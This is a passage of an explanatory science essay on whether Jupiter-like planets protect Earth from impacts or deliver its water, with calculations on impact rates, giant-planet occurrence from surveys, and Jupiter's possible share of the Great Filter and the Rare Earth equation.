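Grazier thinks giant planets also help life by delivering volatiles, substances such as water that evaporate easily. Jupiter tends to leave bodies on orbits whose farthest point from the Sun is near its own orbit, wherever they started. These bodies hit Earth at lower speeds than comets from farther out, so Earth is more likely to keep the material they bring and less likely to lose part of its atmosphere in the impact.

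The advantage in speed is smaller than Grazier suggests. For the gentlest possible impact, he gives 8.9 kilometers per second for a body from Jupiter's distance and 12.2 for one from 100 AU, which would carry 1.9 times the energy for the same mass. But these speeds leave out the pull of Earth's gravity, which makes anything falling from that far away hit at no less than about 11.2 kilometers per second. With gravity included, the speeds are about 14.3 and 16.6 kilometers per second, and the faster body carries about a third more energy.

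The quantity of water is a more serious problem. Kane and Miles cite an average chance of 2.33 × 10⁻⁹ that a long-period comet hits Earth on any one trip past the Sun. Applied to the passes in Grazier's runs with today's planets, this gives

2.02 million × 2.33 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.005 impacts

from 30,000 particles, or about one impact for every 6 million bodies. Earth's oceans contain about 0.00023 Earth masses of water. To deliver that much at this rate, the region among the giant planets would have needed nearly 1,500 Earth masses of pure ice, more than four times the mass of Jupiter. Bodies on less tilted orbits hit Earth more often, but even a chance ten times higher would require about 150 Earth masses.

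Other evidence counts against comets as the main source of Earth's water. Anslow and colleagues estimate that short-period comets brought the early Earth about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of material, roughly 0.2 percent of the mass of the oceans. According to *Isotopic composition of cometary water and the origin of Earth's oceans* (2025), the proportion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is one to three times as high in comets as in seawater, so many comets are a poor match. Comets may also have been a poor source of the ingredients of life. In 54 percent of the histories that Anslow and colleagues simulated, no comet brought hydrogen cyanide to dry land at the concentration they assume early chemistry needed.

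The case for delivery is much stronger for the period when the giant planets were still growing. *Clues for Solar System Formation from Meteorites and their Parent Bodies* (2025) describes how Jupiter and Saturn scattered nearby bodies in all directions as they rapidly gathered gas. Some reached the region where the rocky planets were forming, and models suggest they could have brought a few times as much water as Earth has now. *Different arrival times of CM and CI-like bodies* (2025) starts from bodies between Saturn and Uranus that total about one Earth mass and are 10 percent water. It estimates that about 0.001 Earth masses of water reached the region of the rocky planets, or about four times the water in Earth's oceans.

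But Jupiter may also have kept water from reaching Earth. *Diversity of Exoplanets* (2025) describes a scenario in which Jupiter, once it reached 20 to 30 Earth masses, stopped volatile-rich material from drifting inward. Kane and Wittenmyer (2024) write in *Eccentricity Distribution Beyond the Snow Line and Implications for Planetary Habitability* that it is difficult to say how much of the rocky planets' water the giants delivered. Grazier's proposal is plausible, but it does not establish that a planet needs a giant planet like Jupiter to have oceans.

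### The shape and tilt of the orbit

In all these comparisons, the giant planets stayed close to their present orbits. In their fourth paper, Horner and Jones repeated their simulations of asteroids and short-period comets, varying the shape and tilt of Jupiter's orbit. The orbit's real eccentricity is 0.049, and they tried 0.01 and 0.10. At eccentricities much above 0.10, the outer Solar System quickly became unstable.

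Asteroid impacts were typically about 50 percent more frequent when the giant planet's orbital eccentricity was 0.10 than when it was 0.01. On a more eccentric orbit, Jupiter comes closer to the asteroid belt at perihelion and can disturb the belt's outer edge. The ν6 resonance also widens and moves farther out into the belt. Impacts by short-period comets showed the same trend, but more weakly. Whatever the eccentricity, impacts still peaked when the planet had about a quarter of Jupiter's mass.

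Tilt had a larger effect on asteroids. Jupiter's orbit is inclined by 1.3 degrees, and raising this to 5 degrees produced 1.5 to 2 times as many asteroid impacts. At 25 degrees, the asteroid belt lost more than half its members within 10 million years for every planet but the smallest. Earth would suffer a heavy bombardment, then a long quiet period with few asteroids left to hit it. If the orbit was tilted from the beginning, the bombardment would end before complex life could appear, and the giant planet might turn out to be protective. The same bombardment could be catastrophic if the orbit became tilted billions of years later. Short-period comets became slightly less dangerous as the tilt increased.

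To test higher eccentricities for Jupiter's orbit, Kane and Miles left out the other planets. They started particles on circular orbits between 3 and 8 AU, excluding those within 1 AU of Jupiter's orbit, and recorded how many crossed Earth's orbit within a million years. With Jupiter alone at its real eccentricity, 4.6 percent crossed. The share rose to 12.7 percent at an eccentricity of 0.10. It reached 56.6 percent at 0.23 and 79.6 percent at 0.30, both more than ten times the share at the real eccentricity. With Jupiter at its real eccentricity, adding Saturn raised the share to 49.3 percent, and then adding Uranus and Neptune lowered it slightly to 45.4 percent.

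The tenfold increase therefore applies to a planet without large companions. With all four giants on their present orbits, almost half the particles already reach Earth's orbit, so changing Jupiter's eccentricity could do little more than double that share. These percentages also measure only how many particles reach Earth's orbit. An eccentric giant might remove them quickly too, in which case impacts would rise by less than the number of Earth-crossing bodies.

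More scattering does not necessarily mean more water. Kane and Wittenmyer suggest that eccentric giants could produce planets with at least ten times Earth's water. But *Effects of Outer Giant Planets on In Situ Formation of Inner Super-Earths* cites simulations in which slightly more eccentric orbits for Jupiter and Saturn left the young Earth without a supply of water. The first result concerns the icy bodies that an eccentric giant can throw inward after the planets have formed, while the second concerns the water-rich material it can remove before the forming planets absorb it.

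Giant planets found far from their stars often have eccentric orbits. Kane and Wittenmyer examined 195 planets of at least 0.3 M_J beyond the snow line, the distance from a star at which water can freeze, about 2.7 AU for the Sun. The planets' median eccentricity was 0.23, almost five times Jupiter's, and their median mass was about 5 M_J, partly because heavier planets are easier to detect. Horner and Jones tested no eccentricity above 0.10 and no mass above 2 M_J, so their results do not cover a typical planet in this sample. A planetary system with a cold giant planet may have a very different history of impacts from the solar system's.

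## What a rare Jupiter would explain about the absence of aliens

The Milky Way is more than 10 billion years old and about 100,000 light-years across. A civilization spreading at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross it in about 10 million years, so other civilizations have had plenty of time to reach us or to build something we could see. But astronomers have found no trace of any. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

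In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson restated the puzzle in an essay, *The Great Filter – Are We Almost Past It?* He used the name Great Filter for whatever stops nearly all lifeless planets from ever producing a civilization visible across space. It could be one extremely unlikely step or several fairly unlikely ones. His list of steps begins with a suitable star system and continues through the origin of life, complex cells and large-brained animals to humanity's present state. The last step, which we have yet to take, is spreading through space.

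Jupiter would belong at the beginning of this list, as part of a suitable star system. The argument is that Jupiter-like planets are rare, that large impacts are far more frequent without one, that frequent impacts prevent complex life, and that civilizations are therefore rare. Simulations give little support to the claim that impacts are far more frequent without a Jupiter. Even if they were, the rarity of such planets could explain only a small part of why we have found no aliens.

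### How common Jupiter analogues are

Most estimates come from radial-velocity surveys, which measure how a star moves toward and away from us as a planet's gravity pulls on it. Jupiter takes almost 12 years to orbit the Sun, so a survey has to run for many years to find similar planets. Kane and Miles call giant planets beyond the snow line "relatively scarce", even around stars like the Sun.

In 2016, Robert Wittenmyer and colleagues used 17 years of observations by the Anglo-Australian Planet Search to estimate how common giant planets are. Benjamin Fulton and colleagues made another estimate in 2021 from a catalogue of 719 stars compiled by Lee Rosenthal and colleagues. In 2023, Aldo Bonomo and colleagues searched for giant planets in 38 systems already known to have small inner planets. Each team counted a different range of planets.

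| Survey | Planet mass (M_J) | Distance from star (AU) | Result, with uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenmyer and colleagues | 0.3–13 | 3–7 | 6.2% of stars (4.6–9.0) |
| Fulton and colleagues | 0.1–19 | 2–8 | 14.1 planets per 100 stars (12.3–16.1) |
| Bonomo and colleagues | 0.3–13 | 1–10 | 9.3% of stars with small inner planets (6.4–17.0) |

The different definitions explain much of the gap between 6 and 14 percent. Dietrich, Ruppert and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Rankings of the Probability for Temperate Terrestrial Worlds*, combine several surveys in a model where giant planets become more common with distance from the star and then level off at about 3 to 5 AU. Suppose that as many giants orbit between 2 and 4 AU as between 4 and 8 AU. The narrower range of 3 to 7 AU would then contain

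14.1 × ln(7/3) ÷ ln(8/2) ≈ 8.6 planets per 100 stars

This still includes planets of 0.1 M_J, about a third of Saturn's mass, which Wittenmyer's team did not count.

About one star in ten is therefore a reasonable round figure. Grazier calls giant planets "ubiquitous", which is hard to reconcile with "scarce", but at this rate the Milky Way has billions of them. Close copies of Jupiter must be rarer, because the surveys also count much heavier planets and many on eccentric orbits. Systems with a second giant like Saturn are rarer still. Kane and Miles found only ten known systems with at least two giants beyond the snow line, although current surveys surely miss many.

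The rate also depends on the star. Spitoni, Palla and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Galactic Habitability*, use a formula for the chance that a star has a gas giant of any kind:

chance = 0.085 × *M*^1.05 × *Z*^1.05

where *M* is the star's mass and *Z* its iron abundance, both relative to the Sun's. A star like the Sun has a chance of 8.5 percent, and one with twice as much iron has about 18 percent. For red dwarfs, the smallest and most numerous stars, the average is only 1.7 percent at the Sun's iron abundance.

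For the Rare Earth argument, the most relevant rate is how often stars with rocky planets also have giant planets. Giants might be more common around these stars than around others, but the astronomer Matteo Pinamonti describes this as unresolved, and the uncertainty range of Bonomo's result is too wide to settle it.

Gaia, a European space telescope that can reveal a planet by its star's tiny wobble across the sky, should provide better estimates of how common Jupiter-like planets are. The Max Planck Institute for Astronomy's *A Bonanza for Astronomy* (2026) announced the mission's fourth data release on December 2, 2026, with five and a half years of observations. ESA's *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond* (2026) reports thousands of new planet candidates. To turn these candidates into an occurrence rate, astronomers have to remove false detections and estimate how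 many planets Gaia missed.

We may learn less from this release about true Jupiter analogues than about heavier planets. Lammers and Winn (2025), in *On the Exoplanet Yield of Gaia Astrometry*, predict that astronomers could use it to measure the masses and periods of about 1,900 planets to within 20 percent. But they expect most of Gaia's detections to be planets of 3 to 13 M_J, at 2 to 5 AU from their stars. A twin of Jupiter is lighter and would complete less than half an orbit in the five and a half years of observations in this release. Lammers and Winn expect the fifth release, which will cover the whole mission, to raise the number of well-measured planets to about 38,000.

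### Wetherill's test with interstellar comets

Wetherill had no such surveys in 1994, so he looked for indirect evidence. If most stars had planets like Jupiter, some of the comets those planets ejected should occasionally pass through the Solar System on hyperbolic orbits, moving too fast for the Sun to hold them. Nobody had seen a comet arrive from another star, which was consistent with his idea that planets as large as Jupiter might be uncommon.

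He recognized that the evidence was weak. He told Croswell that astronomers should have seen one interstellar comet by then according to some estimates, and ten according to others. If the expected number is *m*, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−*m*), which is 37 percent for one expected comet and about 1 in 22,000 for ten. The lack of sightings could be unremarkable or very strong evidence, depending on an estimate that nobody could check.

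Astronomers have since found at least three interstellar objects: ʻOumuamua in 2017, Borisov in 2019 and ATLAS in 2025. Borisov and ATLAS were clearly comets, but ʻOumuamua had no visible cloud of gas or dust. These discoveries remove Wetherill's reason for thinking that Jupiters are rare, but they don't show that such planets are common.

In Grazier's simulations, published before anyone had found an interstellar object, full-sized giant planets ejected 70 percent of the particles and failed Jupiters ejected 58 percent. A galaxy of failed Jupiters would therefore produce about five-sixths as many interstellar comets as a galaxy of real ones, if their systems began with the same amount of debris. The three interstellar objects found so far are too few to detect so small a difference, especially as nobody knows how much debris a typical system starts with. Planet surveys are much better evidence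 of how common Jupiters are.

### What we can learn from having a Jupiter

Wetherill warned that Jupiter's presence in our solar system may be no evidence of how common such planets are. If only systems with a Jupiter produce observers, every observer will find one in its own system, whether such planets orbit most stars or one in a million. He said that an unbiased sample of other planetary systems would solve the problem. Radial-velocity surveys come close to providing one once astronomers correct them for the planets they miss.

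Our Jupiter does provide evidence on a different question, whether observers need one. Let *f* be the fraction of systems with a Jupiter. If observers need a Jupiter, the chance that they see one in their own system is 1. If Jupiters are irrelevant, the chance is *f*. By Bayes' rule, seeing one multiplies the odds of "necessary" against "irrelevant" by

1 ÷ *f*

If *f* is 0.1, the odds that a Jupiter is necessary increase tenfold, so someone who started at 1 to 20 should end up at 1 to 2.

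The boost would be much smaller if a Jupiter were helpful but not necessary. Suppose a system with a Jupiter is 2.5 times as likely to produce observers as one without. About 22 percent of observers would then have a Jupiter, compared with 10 percent if it made no difference, so seeing one would only about double the odds that Jupiters help.

The calculation also assumes that we didn't choose to ask about Jupiter because it is unusual. We could have picked many other features of the Solar System, such as Earth's large moon or the lack of any planet inside Mercury's orbit. Suppose there are 20 independent features, each present in a tenth of systems and none of them relevant to life. A typical system would have two of these features, and 88 percent of systems would have at least one, so finding one after looking through the whole list is no surprise. If we had no other reason to favor any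 of the 20, we would have to divide our initial belief that one of them was necessary by 20, which would more than cancel the tenfold boost for Jupiter.

The astronomer and science writer David Darling makes a related objection in his 2001 book *Life Everywhere*. He argues that Ward and Brownlee chose the features of Earth that suited their case. Every planet is unusual in some way, so Darling asks whether any of Earth's features are "not only unusual but also essential for complex life".

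This objection is weaker against Jupiter than against some other features. Wetherill proposed a physical reason for Jupiter's importance before anyone had measured how rare such planets were, so he did not simply pick a feature already known to be rare. But his reason was that Jupiter hugely reduces comet impacts, and later simulations have not supported that.

### How many impacts complex life can survive

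More frequent impacts would not necessarily prevent complex life. Life took 10 to 30 million years to recover from the end-Permian extinction, which gives a rough minimum for the time it needs between impacts.

Giant impacts now occur about once every 100 million years on average. If the rough overall ratios from the simulations are right, that interval would be about 150 million years with no planet in Jupiter's orbit and about 75 million with a planet of 0.05 Jupiter masses. Even if every impactor were a long-period comet, losing Jupiter would shorten the interval only to 40 million years. Impacts would have to be more than three times as frequent as today for the average interval to fall below 30 million years, and ten times as frequent for it to fall to 10 million.

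If impacts arrive at random, some would still come close together. The chance that another follows within 30 million years is 26 percent at today's rate, 33 percent if the average interval is 75 million years, and 53 percent if it is 40 million. Life would have a harder time, but many gaps would still be long enough for it to recover.

Most giant impacts would probably do less damage than the end-Permian extinction, which killed 90 to 96 percent of species. The damage also depends on the state of the planet at the time. Grazier notes that eruptions in India may already have put many ecosystems under extreme pressure before the impact that ended the dinosaurs. He also cites evidence that the impact triggered the largest pulse of those eruptions.

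A modest protective effect could matter more for impacts large enough to destroy all complex life. If these come at random with an average interval *T*, the chance that a planet avoids them for *t* years is

*e*^(−*t*/*T*)

Animals have existed on Earth for about 600 million years. Suppose *T* is also 600 million years with Jupiter in place. A planet would then have a 37 percent chance of avoiding such an impact for that long. If removing Jupiter made these impacts 2.5 times as frequent, the chance would fall by a factor of 4.5, to 8 percent.

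Nobody knows *T*, and we can learn little about it from Earth's history. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers cannot find that their planet recently suffered a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. Earth's recent history would therefore contain no such impact even if most planets like ours had suffered one. But even a planet that lost all its animals might evolve new ones if its microbes survived.

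Extinctions also open niches for other species. Mammals took over many of the dinosaurs' roles, and humans might never have evolved otherwise. Spitoni and colleagues, discussing nearby exploding stars, add that a cosmic catastrophe may speed up evolution. An occasional impact might therefore make intelligent life more likely, although this could hardly be true at 1,000 times today's rate. In a 2001 review of *Rare Earth*, the planetary scientist James Kasting questioned whether a protective Jupiter affects how common complex life is. His doubt is reasonable for the changes in impact rate that the simulations suggest.

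### Jupiter in the Rare Earth equation

Ward and Brownlee summarized their argument in an equation modeled on the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy. Theirs estimates the number of planets in the Milky Way with complex life:

*N* = N⋆ × n_e × f_g × f_p × f_pm × f_i × f_c × f_l × f_m × f_j × f_me

N⋆ is the number of stars in the galaxy and n_e the average number of planets in a star's habitable zone. The other factors are fractions:

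- f_g: stars in the part of the galaxy suitable for life
- f_p: stars with planets
- f_pm: planets that are rocky
- f_i: habitable planets where microbes arise
- f_c: planets with microbes where complex life evolves
- f_l: the share of a planet's lifetime during which complex life is present
- f_m: planets with a large moon
- f_j: systems with a Jupiter-like planet
- f_me: planets with few enough mass extinctions

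Ward and Brownlee did not calculate *N*, since many of these fractions are little more than guesses.

Jupiter appears directly as f_j, but its supposed benefit is fewer mass extinctions, which f_me already covers. Multiplying the two is correct only if f_me means the fraction of planets *with a Jupiter* that have few enough extinctions. Suppose one system in ten has a Jupiter. Among those systems, 90 percent of the planets have few enough extinctions, and elsewhere none do. The right answer is

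0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

If someone instead measured f_me across all planets, it would already be 0.09. Multiplying it by f_j would give 0.009, a tenth of the correct value. The factors for the evolution and survival of complex life could include the same benefit again, because extinctions affect both.

Other researchers have treated giant planets as a danger. In earlier models of where the galaxy is habitable, Spitoni and colleagues multiplied the chance that a star has an Earth-like planet by the chance that it has no gas giant, because a giant moving inward could destroy or eject its rocky neighbors. In their 2025 paper, they also tried the opposite assumption, that giants help rocky planets form. In a ring about 13,000 light-years from the galaxy's center, this gave about 1.4 times as many Sun-like stars with potentially habitable planets. They report no consensus on which assumption is right,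 yet the Rare Earth equation treats a Jupiter as a requirement.

### Jupiter's share of the Great Filter

A 2013 estimate based on data from the Kepler space telescope put the number of roughly Earth-sized planets in temperate orbits around the Milky Way's Sun-like stars at about 8.8 billion, which rounds to 10 billion. If ours is the only civilization in the galaxy, the Great Filter has to reduce those 10 billion candidates to about one, a reduction of ten orders of magnitude.

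If one system in ten has a Jupiter and complex life strictly needs one, then

10 billion × 0.1 = 1 billion

This is one order of magnitude, so the other steps would have to account for the remaining nine. A filter that also covered other galaxies would have to be stronger, which would make Jupiter's share even smaller.

If a Jupiter is merely helpful, it contributes less. Let *k* be the number of times more likely complex life is in a system with a Jupiter than in one without. Compared with a galaxy where every system has a Jupiter, the number of planets with complex life is lower by the factor

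*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *k*

With *f* at 0.1 and *k* at 4.5, as in the example of impacts that destroy all complex life, the factor is 0.3, a reduction of about half an order of magnitude. The factor cannot fall below *f*, however large *k* is. This limit applies to any benefit a gas giant provides, including the delivery of water. Only 1.7 percent of red dwarfs may have a gas giant, so strictly requiring one would remove about 1.8 orders of magnitude around those stars.

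A stricter definition could raise the limit. If complex life needed a Jupiter on a nearly circular orbit, with a Saturn at the right distance, perhaps only one system in a thousand would qualify, which would make complex life a thousand times rarer. But someone would have to show that each of those details was essential, and the evidence is weak even that complex life needs a Jupiter at all.

If Jupiter does not shield Earth, the Rare Earth hypothesis loses only one of its arguments. It also relies on plate tectonics, a large moon and the difficulty of evolving complex life, none of which depends on Jupiter's effect on impacts. Ćirković therefore went too far in a 2009 review of the Fermi paradox, where he suggested that Horner and Jones's findings, if they held up, would do great damage to the hypothesis as a whole. Ward and Brownlee do not appear to have published a detailed reply to the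 simulations.

The position of the filter matters for our future. In his 2008 essay *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why he hoped that searches for life on Mars would find nothing. If the filter lies in our past, we have already made it through the unlikely step, and the absence of aliens is no reason to expect disaster. If it lies ahead, nearly all civilizations at our stage fail before they become visible across space, and we probably will too. Finding that life had started independently on Mars would suggest that life starts easily, which would make a filter in our future more likely.

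A strict need for a Jupiter would be an early filter, so in Bostrom's terms it would be good news, and evidence against it is slightly bad news. Suppose the other early steps together could supply anything from 0 to 20 orders of magnitude, with equal probability, and that ten are needed. The chance that those steps supply all ten is 50 percent. If Jupiter supplies one, they need to supply only nine, and the chance rises to 55 percent. The range is only an illustration, but the effect is small because our uncertainty about steps such as the origin of life is much larger than the one order of magnitude Jupiter could provide.
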